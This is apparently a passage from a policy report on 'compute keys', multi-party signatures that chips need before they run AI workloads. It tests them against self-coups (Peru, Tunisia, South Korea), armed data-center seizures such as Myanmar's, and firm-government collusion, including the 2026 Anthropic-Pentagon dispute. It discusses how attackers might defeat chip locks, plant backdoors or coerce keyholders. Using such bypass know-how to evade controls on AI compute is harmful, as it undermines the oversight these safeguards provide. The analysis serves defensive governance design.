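| Institution | Peru, 1992 | Tunisia, from 2021 | South Korea, 2024 |
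|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Lost its building the first night; met privately, without effect | Lost its building within a day; voted online eight months later | Voted to end martial law in about two and a half hours |
| Highest courts | Lost many of their judges within days | No Constitutional Court existed to hear the case | Removed the president after four months |
| Armed forces | Supported the leader | Supported the leader | Followed orders reluctantly |
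| Result | Leader stayed until 2000 | Leader won another term in 2024 | Leader reversed course within six hours |

In all three countries the leader moved against the legislature first, because it could contradict him immediately, and dealt with the courts later. Giving courts compute keys could change that order, because a court that can switch off a leader's AI systems by withholding a signature is as urgent a target as a parliament.

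Institutions that held keys would also avoid some of the difficulty the Korean Assembly faced when its members had to get past soldiers and assemble a majority in one room. Keyholders can refuse to renew a licence by doing nothing, even from a jail cell, as long as nobody else can sign for them.

### How the Korean trials have ended so far

The courts punished the people responsible, but slowly. In February 2026, a court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection, finding that he had meant to paralyze the Assembly and had tried to arrest political opponents, including his own party's leader (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). Prosecutors want the death penalty, and an appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*, 2026).

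A separate seven-year sentence against Yoon is already final. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* reports that this was the top court's first ruling in any of his martial law cases, 583 days after the declaration. Part of the case concerned January 2025, when the presidential security service used barricades to block officers who had come to arrest him. Yoon had lost his powers through impeachment weeks earlier, but he still had armed guards willing to protect him.

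On 4 December 2026 another court gave former President Yoon 23 years, reduced from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). Prosecutors have indicted 75 people in total (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*). The Supreme Court did not rule the martial law declaration unconstitutional until November 2026.

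These sentences may deter the next president, but a court that has to hear evidence and appeals before it can act would reach its verdict long after a successful self-coup was over. A court that held a compute key would only have to decide whether it had seen enough to stop signing.

### Five questions for any keyholder

How long a keyholder would last comes down to these questions:

1. Who appoints and removes them?
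2. Who pays them and their staff?
3. Where are the person and the key?
4. What law could compel them to sign, or to hand over the key?
5. How fast could someone install a replacement whose signature the chips accept?

A key doesn't automatically pass to a successor the way the powers of an ordinary office do. When Fujimori replaced a judge, the new judge had the old one's powers at once. But a decree can't change the public keys that a chip accepts, so if a dismissed judge keeps the private key, the successor can't sign. The leader must then obtain the key or persuade enough of the other keyholders to approve a new one. If the key is in a safe at the courthouse, though, the successor inherits it. A judge who retires normally could also keep the key and refuse to cooperate, so the remaining keyholders need some way to transfer a key without its current holder's help.

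The table applies the questions to seven kinds of keyholder. Its entries are rough judgments, and the details vary by country.

| Keyholder | Who removes and pays it | Where it is | What could compel it | How fast a leader could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | Legislature, on paper; the leader, in Peru | Usually the capital | New statute or emergency decree | Days to months |
| Legislature's appointee | Legislature | The capital | Majority vote | Hours, if the majority is loyal |
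| Executive agency | Often the head of government | The capital | Direct order | The same day |
| State or province | Its own voters and taxpayers | Its own territory | National law; direct rule in some countries | Weeks or longer |
| Citizen panel | Whoever runs and funds the selection | Members' homes | Domestic law and threats | One new draw |
| Allied state | Its own voters and taxpayers | Abroad | Trade and military pressure | Not directly |
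| International staff | Member states | Abroad, if the treaty says so | Sanctions; pressure on members | Months |

One advantage of courts that the table doesn't show is that some already approve secret government requests. A special American court has reviewed applications for foreign intelligence surveillance since 1978, so judges could probably learn to handle classified AI workloads. But they would need their own technical staff. A leader who can't remove a judge may also still be able to choose which judge hears the request, though assigning judges at random would make that harder.

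Whether a legislature can resist a self-coup depends almost entirely on who has the majority. Yoon faced an Assembly controlled by the opposition, and only 18 of his own party's 108 members joined the vote against him. If his party had held most of the seats and split in the same proportion, it would have been hard to reach the 151 votes needed. A legislature with two keys could therefore give one to the largest opposition party.

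An American state has its own police and payroll, and the president can't dismiss its governor. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order state officials to administer its programs, though Congress can pass a law that overrides a state's role in one. Other federations protect their regions less. Spain's government dismissed the Catalan government in October 2017 with the Senate's approval, and India's central government can take over a state. Many governors belong to the leader's party, so requiring signatures from several states run by different parties offers more protection than giving a key to one governor.

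Citizens chosen by lot owe their position to nobody, provided that the draw is honest. Police can find them at home if their names are public, but keeping the names secret makes it hard for outsiders to check that the panel exists. Whoever runs the lottery and issues the members' keys therefore needs at least as much protection as the members do.

Allied states are the hardest keyholders on the list to remove, but they may still choose to sign. Foreign governments pushed Fujimori into elections and then accepted a settlement that left him in charge. Chin and Wright think self-coups have become more common partly because democracies have grown less willing to punish coup leaders by withholding recognition, aid or trade. An ally that needs the leader's military support may quickly accept the new government as legitimate.

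A government can hurt international staff despite their legal immunities. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which interfered with their banking and other services even though they were outside the country. Staff with a key would need salaries, bank accounts and computer systems that don't depend on the country whose leader they might refuse.

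In the nine-key example, a self-coup that takes the legislature's, court's and citizen panel's keys gives the executive four (E, L, J and C). Under the 5-of-9 rule, the executive then needs one more signature. If the rule instead requires four of the six domestic keys and two of the three foreign ones, the executive has already met the domestic requirement but still needs two signatures from among the allies and the international body.

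### American agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

American law no longer protects most regulators from the president, which weakens the case for making one a keyholder, even if it has fixed terms and technical staff. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress can't limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected the members of such bodies.

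A dismissed keyholder who eventually won in court might still win too late to stop the self-coup. The ABA Journal reports that Trump dismissed two of the FTC's five members in March 2025 without giving a cause. One of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, won in two lower courts but lost in the Supreme Court 15 months after her dismissal, and she spent most of those months out of office.

The Court left some room for other institutions, but not much basis for making one a keyholder. *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion named federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices that don't necessarily come with executive power. On the same day, however, the Court decided a case about a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, on the narrow ground that the administration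 had failed to let her argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The vote was 5–4, and Cook can stay only until the lower courts resolve the dispute, according to the Texas Standard.

Roberts also wrote that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions," as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. An expert who examines AI workloads and reports to Congress would probably fit that description. An official whose signature decides whether a company may run its chips looks much more like someone carrying out a law. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that Congress can't give executive work to an officer it can remove. The legality of a legislature's keyholder in the United States is therefore uncertain, however well it scores on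 the five questions.

A court could hold a key more safely if the law had it decide as it does on warrants, by judging a specific request against a legal standard. A company could also agree by contract to require an outside signature. No official would be exercising government power under that arrangement, but a later law could forbid the contract.

### When seats fall empty

A leader who can't win keyholders over may be able to remove them and leave their seats empty. Suppose a five-member panel needs three signatures to authorize a workload, and the leader removes three members. The two who remain can still authorize it together if the rules require only a majority of the members in office, but not if each vacancy counts as a refusal.

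If the required majority shrinks when members are removed, a leader can gain control of a five-member panel without appointing anyone. A leader with two loyal members is one signature short on the full panel. If the leader removes two of the other three, the loyal members become a majority of the three who remain.

Some American agencies set their quorum as a share of the members in office, and others require a fixed number. The FTC needs only a majority of the members in office, so it could continue after the 2025 dismissals. The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Its two remaining members kept deciding cases between 2008 and 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that they had no authority to do so. After Trump dismissed a member in January 2025, the board again lacked a quorum for most of the year.

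A fixed number of signatures is also much easier for a chip to check than a majority that shrinks as seats empty. A chip can't detect that a keyholder has died, resigned or gone to prison, so applying a shrinking majority would require a signed statement of which seats are occupied. Whoever issued that statement could lower the threshold by declaring a seat empty.

Vacancies on South Korea's Constitutional Court nearly prevented it from removing Yoon. The court has nine seats, and removing a president takes six votes. Three seats were empty when the Assembly impeached Yoon, so any one of the six remaining justices could have blocked his removal. Han Duck-soo, the prime minister who became acting president, refused to appoint the three justices the Assembly had chosen. The next acting president appointed two of them, and the eight justices then voted unanimously to remove Yoon.

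In November 2026 a court sentenced Han to three years in prison over the appointments. It found that he had exploited vacancies that could have kept the Constitutional Court from proceeding with the impeachment trial, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea's ex-PM Han Duck-soo gets 3 years' jail*. An earlier attempt to remove him from office had failed. Choi (2026), in a Korean-language report for iNews24, writes that in March 2025 five of the eight constitutional justices found the delay unlawful, but only one of them, who was among the three whose appointments he had held up, voted to remove him.

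Empty seats helped Yoon because a court without enough votes leaves the president in office. A compute panel's default should instead harm whoever is best able to create vacancies. A panel meant to stop a self-coup should therefore count an empty seat as a refusal, so that vacancies turn off the chips and hurt a leader who needs them.

#### What the strict rule costs in quiet times

The same rule lets a saboteur or foreign state shut down a lawful government's AI by removing three keyholders. Ordinary retirements and slow appointments can also leave seats empty. Suppose each seat is empty 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. Three or more will then be empty about 0.9 percent of the time, or three days a year. Exactly two will be empty 7 percent of the time, and on those days all three remaining members must sign, so each has a veto. The 10 percent is only illustrative, and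 a legislature that refuses to confirm anyone would produce much worse figures, because the vacancies would come together.

Alternates make it less likely that the panel will have too few signers. Each member could have a named alternate abroad, with a separate key that works only when two sitting members certify that the seat is empty. If an alternate is also available 90 percent of the time, a seat goes unfilled only 1 percent of the time, and the panel falls below three signers for about five minutes a year. The alternates can keep hospitals and businesses running if members die in a plane crash, and can refuse to sign, as the members would have, if the members are purged.

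Having alternate keyholders abroad carries its own risks. Two disloyal members could falsely certify a vacancy to replace a stubborn colleague with a more pliable alternate, so the members must not choose the alternates. An alternate abroad may also have family at home whom the leader could threaten. And a host country that wants good relations with the leader could ask the alternate to leave.

#### How long old signatures should last

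If the panel signed a 30-day licence the day before a self-coup, the leader could have full use of the compute for a month without anyone's further consent. South Korea's crisis lasted six hours, so even a daily licence might not have expired before it ended. In Peru, more than seven months passed before voters elected a new congress, so a weekly licence would have come up for renewal early enough to make a difference.

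The automated service that issues the licences must not keep signing for a keyholder after police arrest them. It could stop signing unless the keyholder confirms every few days that they are free and still consent. A captor could force the keyholder to confirm, but would need them alive and cooperative each time. The service would also stop signing for a keyholder who missed a confirmation because of illness, which is another reason to have alternates.

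Using long licences and relying on keyholders to shorten them when danger approaches would be risky. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* reports that an opposition lawmaker warned of imminent martial law in August 2024 and that most people dismissed the warning as partisan talk.

#### How much staggered terms help

If five members serve ten-year terms and one term ends every two years, a president who appoints replacements can fill two seats in a four-year term, so the president's appointees can't supply three signatures. A president who serves eight years can fill four seats. To limit that president to two appointments, the terms would have to end at least four years apart. Each member would then serve at least 20 years, which is a long time to trust anyone's judgment about AI.

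Dividing appointments among several appointers works better than giving keyholders very long terms. A court, the opposition and an allied state could each fill one seat, with the president filling the other two. Staggered terms would still slow down a leader who had captured one of the other appointers. They don't protect against vacancies caused by death or dismissal, and they work badly if members must leave when their terms expire, even without a successor, because the leader can then create a vacancy by delaying the appointment. Members should stay until they are lawfully replaced, within some limit.

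### Keyholders whom the voters can't remove

The features that help keyholders survive a self-coup also keep an honestly elected government from controlling them. Voters might choose a president who promises to use AI in tax enforcement or border control, and a foreign ministry and a retired judge could refuse to allow it. Roberts argues similarly in *Slaughter* that officials who exercise the president's power must be removable so that they stay accountable to the president, and the president to the people. Someone who thinks Yoon was dangerous can still find this convincing, because self-coups are rare and the keyholders would have their veto all the time.

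One reply is to confine that veto to the uses that matter most in a self-coup. The outside keyholders' consent would be needed only for steps such as training a new frontier model, running AI that commands armed force, or giving one office an exceptionally large number of AI copies. The three foreign keyholders could still stop lawful work of these kinds by refusing together, but an unreasonable refusal would only delay a military program or a training run. Hospitals, tax offices and ordinary businesses would keep running because the outside keyholders would have no say over them.

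General-purpose AI is hard to sort by purpose. A model that schedules trains can also plan arrests, and a leader could claim it was only scheduling trains. Limits on the amount of computation are easier to enforce than limits on its purpose, because chips can measure how much they perform. A rule might require foreign signatures only when a government office's AI use exceeds a generous limit. But the leader could spread the work over many offices, so the rule would also need to limit the government's total use.

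The government could also have a slow way to override a refusal by the foreign keyholders. For example, the override might require a two-thirds vote of the legislature after 60 days and another after an election. A leader who has captured the legislature could use the same route, so the delay has to be long enough for the public and the courts to react. The override would also let domestic keyholders authorize work alone, so the rule would no longer fully stop domestic capture.

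Limiting keyholders to narrow powers also gives a leader less of an excuse to override them. Fujimori justified closing Congress by saying it was obstructing reform, and Yoon, according to The Korea Times, told the appeals court he had declared martial law to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. Keyholders who hold up routine government business would make that excuse more believable. If they can refuse only exceptional uses, a leader who accuses them of obstruction has to tell the public which use they refused.

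## Armed seizure of a data center: what keys can do against physical possession

A head of government attempting a self-coup works mostly through orders and appointments, but soldiers can occupy the data center first and deal with the keyholders later. Whether they can then use its chips depends on how the lock works, how much time is left on the current licence, and which keyholders they can reach.

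### Who takes the building, and what comes with it

Soldiers from the country's own army who seize a data center want to use the AI immediately, because most coups succeed or fail within days. They can also find most of the domestic keyholders and their families.

A foreign invader has more time. It can run the site for months, or ship the chips home for its own laboratories to work on. But keyholders in allied states have strong reasons to refuse to cooperate, and those in the defending country's capital may not have been captured.

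A government might need only a decree and a few police officers to take over a foreign company's data center on its own soil, and local staff may think the law obliges them to obey. However, the company's leaders and its home government are out of the host state's reach, so the host state may not hold any of the keys. This case is becoming more important as American companies build large AI data centers in the Gulf.

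Anyone who captures a working site gets its chips, its staff, the models running there and any remaining licence time. A site with 100,000 H100-class chips could run between 1,000 and 10 million human-equivalent AI copies, based on calculations by Davidson and colleagues.

The staff matter because hardware on this scale breaks often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or almost nine times a day. An occupier who scared off the technicians would soon struggle to train anything large, though hardware failures would be less disruptive to running an existing model.

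Keys protect a captured site's computing power better than its models, which are the easiest thing to take away. A chip can't use encrypted weights, so a running model has to be readable somewhere. If the company doesn't use enclaves, an administrator can copy the weights. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, take up about 0.7 terabytes at one byte each and would fit on a portable drive. Enclaves make copying harder, but Petrie and Aarne point out that a data thief might need to break into only one device, while someone evading licences might have to alter thousands or millions.

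### Locks that a frightened engineer can open

Early on 1 February 2021, as Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government, soldiers with rifles and wire cutters raided data centers in Yangon and other cities. They ordered technicians at gunpoint to switch off the internet, and they cut wires without knowing what the wires did, according to The Japan Times (2021). Inquirer's *How Myanmar's military moved in on the telecoms sector* reports that employees at one data center resisted, and soldiers held them at gunpoint and smashed monitors to threaten them.

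The Internet Society's *National shutdown* notes that internet providers in Myanmar went offline at different times, which suggests that the country had no central "off" switch. The army had to send people to many sites, but it did so in one night.

Those soldiers wanted to turn something off, which is easier than making a locked chip run. The same threats would defeat a procedural key, which is a signature that only the site's staff rules or software require. An engineer with administrator rights can delete the check, and probably will at gunpoint. With a hardware-enforced key, the chip itself checks the signature, and nobody in the building can supply one.

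Keys add almost no protection against an armed seizure if the site's best engineer, cooperating fully with the soldiers, could start a workload without the keyholders.

Locks in firmware fall somewhere in between. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but low in tamper resistance. Ansari quotes a RAND report's warning that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." Nvidia designed those features to keep cloud customers' data separate.

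A hardware lock can also protect the staff. Some shops put up signs saying that employees can't open the safe, because it is pointless to threaten someone who can't comply. A company could also publicize that its engineers can't bypass the lock, if this is true and soldiers are likely to believe it.

Having headquarters abroad didn't protect telecom companies in Myanmar from the army. *A digital firewall in Myanmar built with guns and wire cutters* reports that the country's two foreign-owned operators, Telenor and Ooredoo, complied with many of the army's demands, including nightly internet shutdowns. The *Myanmar Internet Briefing Paper* cites a Reuters report from July 2021 that the junta had banned telecom executives from leaving the country. To protect employees who are effectively hostages, a company may well sign a licence. A government with no staff at the site is therefore a better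 keyholder than the company when the threat is the host state.

### What happens when someone opens the enclosure

Soldiers who can't get a signature may try to remove the lock. Petrie and Aarne propose sealing the chip and its auxiliary processor in an enclosure that is either tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector later that somebody opened it. A tamper-responsive one acts immediately:

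1. Sensors continuously measure the electrical properties of a fine mesh in the enclosure's walls. A battery keeps them running if the power goes out.
2. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes those measurements.
3. The enclosure erases its secret keys, permanently disables the chip, or both.

Erasing the keys protects any data the chip has encrypted. Disabling the chip also prevents someone from removing the lock and using the chip.

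Ansari argues, by analogy with nuclear inspections, that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing AI chips. That makes sense against a government that wants to cheat on a treaty secretly. But soldiers who have openly seized a data center don't care whether an inspector later finds marks on the chips, so a design meant to stop them needs tamper response.

Petrie and Aarne say the public literature suggests that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat. When they wrote, four devices had the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. They concede that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

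AI chips are also harder to seal than the small security devices that these enclosures usually protect. One recent Nvidia chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to release that heat while keeping tools out. A sealed unit is hard to repair, and a false alarm could destroy an expensive chip. Aarne and Petrie add that the protections would probably still need occasional inspections, but an occupying army can turn the inspectors away.

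These sources disagree about how many chips a state could unlock. Ansari thinks that editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a very capable state. Petrie and Aarne think that a state openly breaking an agreement might assign thousands of experts to the problem and develop a process it could repeat on many chips.

How well keys protect a captured data center depends largely on how long the attacker has. Suppose a workstation needs one day to unlock a chip, and the site has 100,000 chips. Ten workstations would take about 27 years, and a thousand would take 100 days. Neither would help a military faction trying to win a coup within a week, but a rich invader might accept 100 days. A flaw in the lock's software would be much worse, because the attacker could exploit it on every chip at once.

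A location check may also stop an invader from using the chips after shipping them home. A chip can exchange timed messages with trusted servers to show roughly where it is. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometers from the server. Ansari rates software versions of this check as near-term. If the chip must pass the check to keep running, it stops working after the move. The check doesn't help while the invader runs the chips where they are.

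### How much licence time the attacker captures

Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example of how long a set of chip rules might last. A clock in the device tracks the time, and the chip locks when the period ends. If soldiers seize a site at a random moment during a 90-day licence, they get 45 days of use on average, compared with 3.5 days under a 7-day licence.

Soldiers who know the renewal date can seize the data center the day after it and get nearly the full term. A designer should therefore plan for losing the full 90 or 7 days, rather than the half that would be lost on average if the seizure came at a random time.

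Shortening the licence from 90 days to 7 raises the number of renewals from about 4 a year to 52. At each one, a keyholder can refuse, bargain or miss the deadline. If every renewal independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious delay, the chance of at least one in a year rises from about 4 percent to 41 percent.

Keyholders can reduce the risk that a late signature stops the data center by renewing licences early. Suppose they renew every r days, and each licence lasts g days beyond the next renewal date. A signature can then be up to g days late without stopping the data center. But soldiers who seize the site can run it for g + r/2 days on average, and for at most g + r days. Each day added to g to protect users such as hospitals from late signatures also gives the soldiers one more day.

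| Days between renewals | Spare days | Renewals per year | Average days captured | Most days captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | About 4 | 45 | 90 |
| 30 | 0 | About 12 | 15 | 30 |
| 7 | 0 | About 52 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 7 | 3 | About 52 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 365 | 3.5 | 4 |

Renewing the licence daily with three spare days looks better than renewing it weekly with none. Soldiers who seize the site can use the chips for the same time on average before the licence expires, but the maximum is shorter, and honest users have three days to fix a missed signature. However, an automated service would have to sign every day, so somebody outside the site must notice the seizure and stop the service. If the service is in the same building, the soldiers can keep renewing the licence themselves.

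Even a daily licence could outlast a crisis as short as South Korea's, so short licences are more useful for preventing a new regime from using the site to consolidate power over the following weeks than for stopping the initial power grab. They matter most against an invader or host state that wants to run the data center for years.

In Petrie's off-switch design, a restarted chip needs a new licence, so staff may be able to cancel the time left on the current licences by cutting the power as soldiers enter the site. But bombing a power station would also disable the defenders' chips until they received new licences. A chip that stores an expiry date and keeps time with a battery avoids that problem, but cutting its power wouldn't cancel its licence.

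### Keyholders at gunpoint

Soldiers who need signatures will look for people who can sign. One common protection is a duress code, a second PIN that appears to work normally but secretly raises an alarm. Duress codes are hard to use with compute keys because the chip checks the signature at once. If the duress PIN produced a bad signature, the chips wouldn't start and the captors would know why.

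A duress PIN would have to produce a valid signature while warning the other keyholders, who could then refuse to sign. But if the captive is the last signer the soldiers need, the chips will start anyway. The scheme could limit a licence signed under duress to an hour, but captors who know this can hold the keyholder and demand another signature every hour.

A built-in delay is harder to get around. If the signing device waits 24 hours before releasing a signature, the captors have to hold the keyholder for a day, and the other keyholders have time to notice that something is wrong. But urgent legitimate requests also have to wait the same 24 hours.

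In the nine-key example, soldiers who forced all six domestic keyholders to sign would still need two signatures from abroad under the four-and-two rule.

### A refusal from abroad: the junta's billion dollars

Three days after the coup in Myanmar, the junta tried to move about $1 billion that the country's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Reuters' *U.S. blocked Myanmar junta attempt to empty $1 billion New York Fed* (2021) reports that the Fed's safeguards blocked the transfer first. According to S&P Global, US officials then stalled until an executive order gave them legal authority to block it indefinitely. The Reuters story relies on three unnamed people, and the New York Fed and the US Treasury declined to comment.

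The generals had installed a new central bank governor and detained the reformist deputy governor, Bo Bo Nge, as Reuters also reports. The request therefore came from the office that was supposed to control the account, but the people holding the money were in New York, where the generals couldn't arrest them. A foreign compute key is meant to work in a similar way. The same army easily got into data centers at home.

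Asia Business Daily's *US Blocks Myanmar Military's Attempt to Withdraw $1 Billion* reports that the funds were blocked automatically because they were on a "grey list" over alleged drug-related money laundering, so the coup itself did not trigger the block. President Joe Biden signed the order on 10 February, six days after the attempted transfer, and without the list the money might have been gone by then.

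The agreement that gives a foreign keyholder its key could let it withhold signatures for a fixed period, such as 14 days, whenever control of the other government is in dispute. The keyholder would also need legal authority to refuse a request that has all the required signatures from the capital.

Someone still has to decide who the legitimate government is. The New York Fed's procedures provide for consulting the State Department when events may affect control of an account. A source quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Denying Junta Access to Myanmar's Foreign Reserves Seen as Key Anti-Coup Goal* said Biden's order deliberately included the central bank in its definition of Myanmar's government. The decision was political, as an ally's decision about a compute key would be. It was also easier, because the Fed could leave money frozen for years, while switching off a data center could quickly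 hurt people who had nothing to do with the coup.

### Turning the keys against the defenders

An attacker may be satisfied with turning the chips off, especially if the defending country's army uses AI. Under the four-and-two rule, an invader could kill three domestic keyholders and wait for the defenders' licences to expire, while under the 5-of-9 rule it would have to kill five. The four-and-two rule therefore protects better against domestic soldiers but makes it easier for a foreign enemy to cause a shutdown. Shorter licences make that shutdown come sooner.

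A remote stop key would be even more dangerous, because whoever stole it could act before the defenders could replace anyone. If soldiers had cut the cables, as they did in Myanmar, a stop command could not reach the captured site but would still reach the defenders' connected chips elsewhere. Expiring licences are safer, because the defenders have until the licence runs out to find other signers.

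The lock could also contain a hidden weakness. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant a backdoor that disables chips on a certain signal or at a certain time, or causes subtle errors in them, as the Stuxnet computer attack did in Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Aarne and Petrie describe a related danger, in which a state secretly finds a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to renew everyone else's.

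Licensing each device separately would limit the damage, because keyholders could refuse to renew licences at a captured site while renewing the rest. A fallback ruleset could keep some ordinary services running. Aarne and Petrie also suggest accepting a licence signed by any one of several major states, so that all of them would have to refuse before a chip stopped. That protects the defenders well, but an invader or junta would need only one friendly state to sign.

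Exempting the army's chips would prevent an enemy from using keys to switch them off, but it would also leave them unlocked for a mutinous general, one of the people the scheme is meant to stop. The exemption would be a large one, because, as Aarne and Petrie observe, whoever controls the AI of a largely AI-based military effectively controls the country.

To keep its government's systems available after an invasion, Estonia stores copies of essential state records in a data center in Luxembourg, which agreed in 2017 to treat the site as inviolable, much like an embassy. A country could similarly put a backup signing service and some alternate keyholders in an allied state, so that killing officials in the capital wouldn't shut down its remaining data centers.

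Estonia's "data embassy" in Luxembourg was built to preserve records rather than to approve their use, and no invasion has tested it yet. Luxembourg has promised to keep its own police out, but that promise wouldn't settle which of two rival Estonian governments should have access. In such a dispute, Luxembourg would face the same question as the New York Fed.

### Destroyed buildings, copied weights and unlocked chips

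Keys can't protect a data center from an attacker who only wants to destroy it, because the attacker can do that without entering the building or getting anybody's signature. In March 2026, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

A good lock might encourage invaders to destroy the chips, because they have less reason to preserve chips they can't use. Keeping spare capacity in several countries helps limit the loss, but each additional site is another that someone could seize.

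Refusing to sign also does nothing about weights that soldiers have already copied unencrypted. An encrypted copy would be useless on ordinary hardware, but the chips in the captured data center can decrypt it and will run the model until the licence expires.

Any older chips without locks will keep running even if every keyholder refuses. If they made up a tenth of the 100,000-chip site, the soldiers would still have 10,000 working chips.

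## When the firm and its own government act together

A company and its own government acting together are the hardest of the six threats to plan for, because most of the domestic keyholders who could refuse them work for the company or answer to the government. The company already has the chips and the engineers, whom soldiers would need if they captured a data center. The government makes the rules, can declare the whole project secret, and commands the police, whom company leaders would have to fear if they misused a data center on their own.

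### How three keys become six

In the nine-key example, the pair starts with the two company officers' keys and the executive's (F1, F2 and E), two short of what the 5-of-9 rule requires. The executive could try to remove the other three domestic keyholders (L, J and C), as in any self-coup, but with the company's help it may not have to. Suppose it classifies a workload as a military secret:

1. The court asks what the workload is for. Everyone who could explain it works for the company or the executive, and they describe it as missile defense. The judge signs, which gives the pair four keys.
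2. The legislature's appointee may not discuss the request with other legislators or show it to an independent engineer. Since a judge has already approved it, the appointee signs too, and the pair has five.
3. Few members of the citizen panel have security clearances. The executive proposes that cleared officials sign for the panel in secret cases, and the same five keyholders approve the change. The pair now has six keys, which is full domestic capture.

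The executive has not dismissed or arrested anyone. Neither partner could easily have done this alone. A company can't forbid a judge to consult outside experts, and an executive would struggle to give a convincing technical explanation without the company's engineers. The four-and-two rule would still stop the pair, as long as changes to the rules also need foreign signatures.

### Compulsion, contract and collusion

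A government can compel a company to cooperate, pay it to, or find that its leaders want the same thing. Keys held inside the company are more useful for stopping a power grab in some of these cases than in others.

| Relationship | What outsiders might notice | Value of the company's own keys |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsion: a law or order obliges an unwilling company to help | A lawsuit, resignations or leaks, unless the order is secret | Some, until the company obeys |
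| Contract: the company sells its services on agreed terms | Negotiations, and sometimes the terms | The company can decline, but a rival may accept |
| Willing collusion: the leaders of both share an unlawful aim and hide it | Possibly nothing | None |

A public fight between a company and its government is therefore some evidence that they aren't colluding, but a quiet relationship could be any of the three. If the government is compelling the company, an outside key helps the company's leaders because they can truthfully reply that they are unable to comply. If the company is colluding willingly, the outside keyholder is the only one left who might refuse.

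The American events of 2026 mostly involve government compulsion and contracts. None was a power grab, but they are the best recent evidence on whether an AI company can refuse its government.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, asked Anthropic to let it use the Claude model for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The best account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department, and gave it three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he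 might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defense, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments such as Hegseth's up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

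The veto that Hegseth objected to was only a term in a contract. Anthropic couldn't change a model or shut it down after delivery. It also couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the military had broken the agreement.

A compute key would have given Anthropic a real veto. If the military's chips had needed a licence signed by the company, the Pentagon's fear that a vendor might disable its AI during a war would have been reasonable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the California court underrated the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. That argument is stronger against a key than against the contract he was writing about. It also supports giving the power to refuse to several outside keyholders instead of the company alone.

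Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had denied it due process, and had misused a statute about sabotage by adversaries. The court also noted that the department can still choose another vendor.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read the second law as requiring no bad motive, so it was enough that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The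 evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at a federal agency. The California court had considered what seems to be the same episode and found it innocent, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, given its record of reversing rulings that favored the executive.

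If the September ruling stands, a company that accepts outside keyholders may lose military contracts because of them. A lock that foreign governments can close is a more obvious operational risk than a model that sometimes declines to answer, though the judges weren't considering compute keys. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials warned that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

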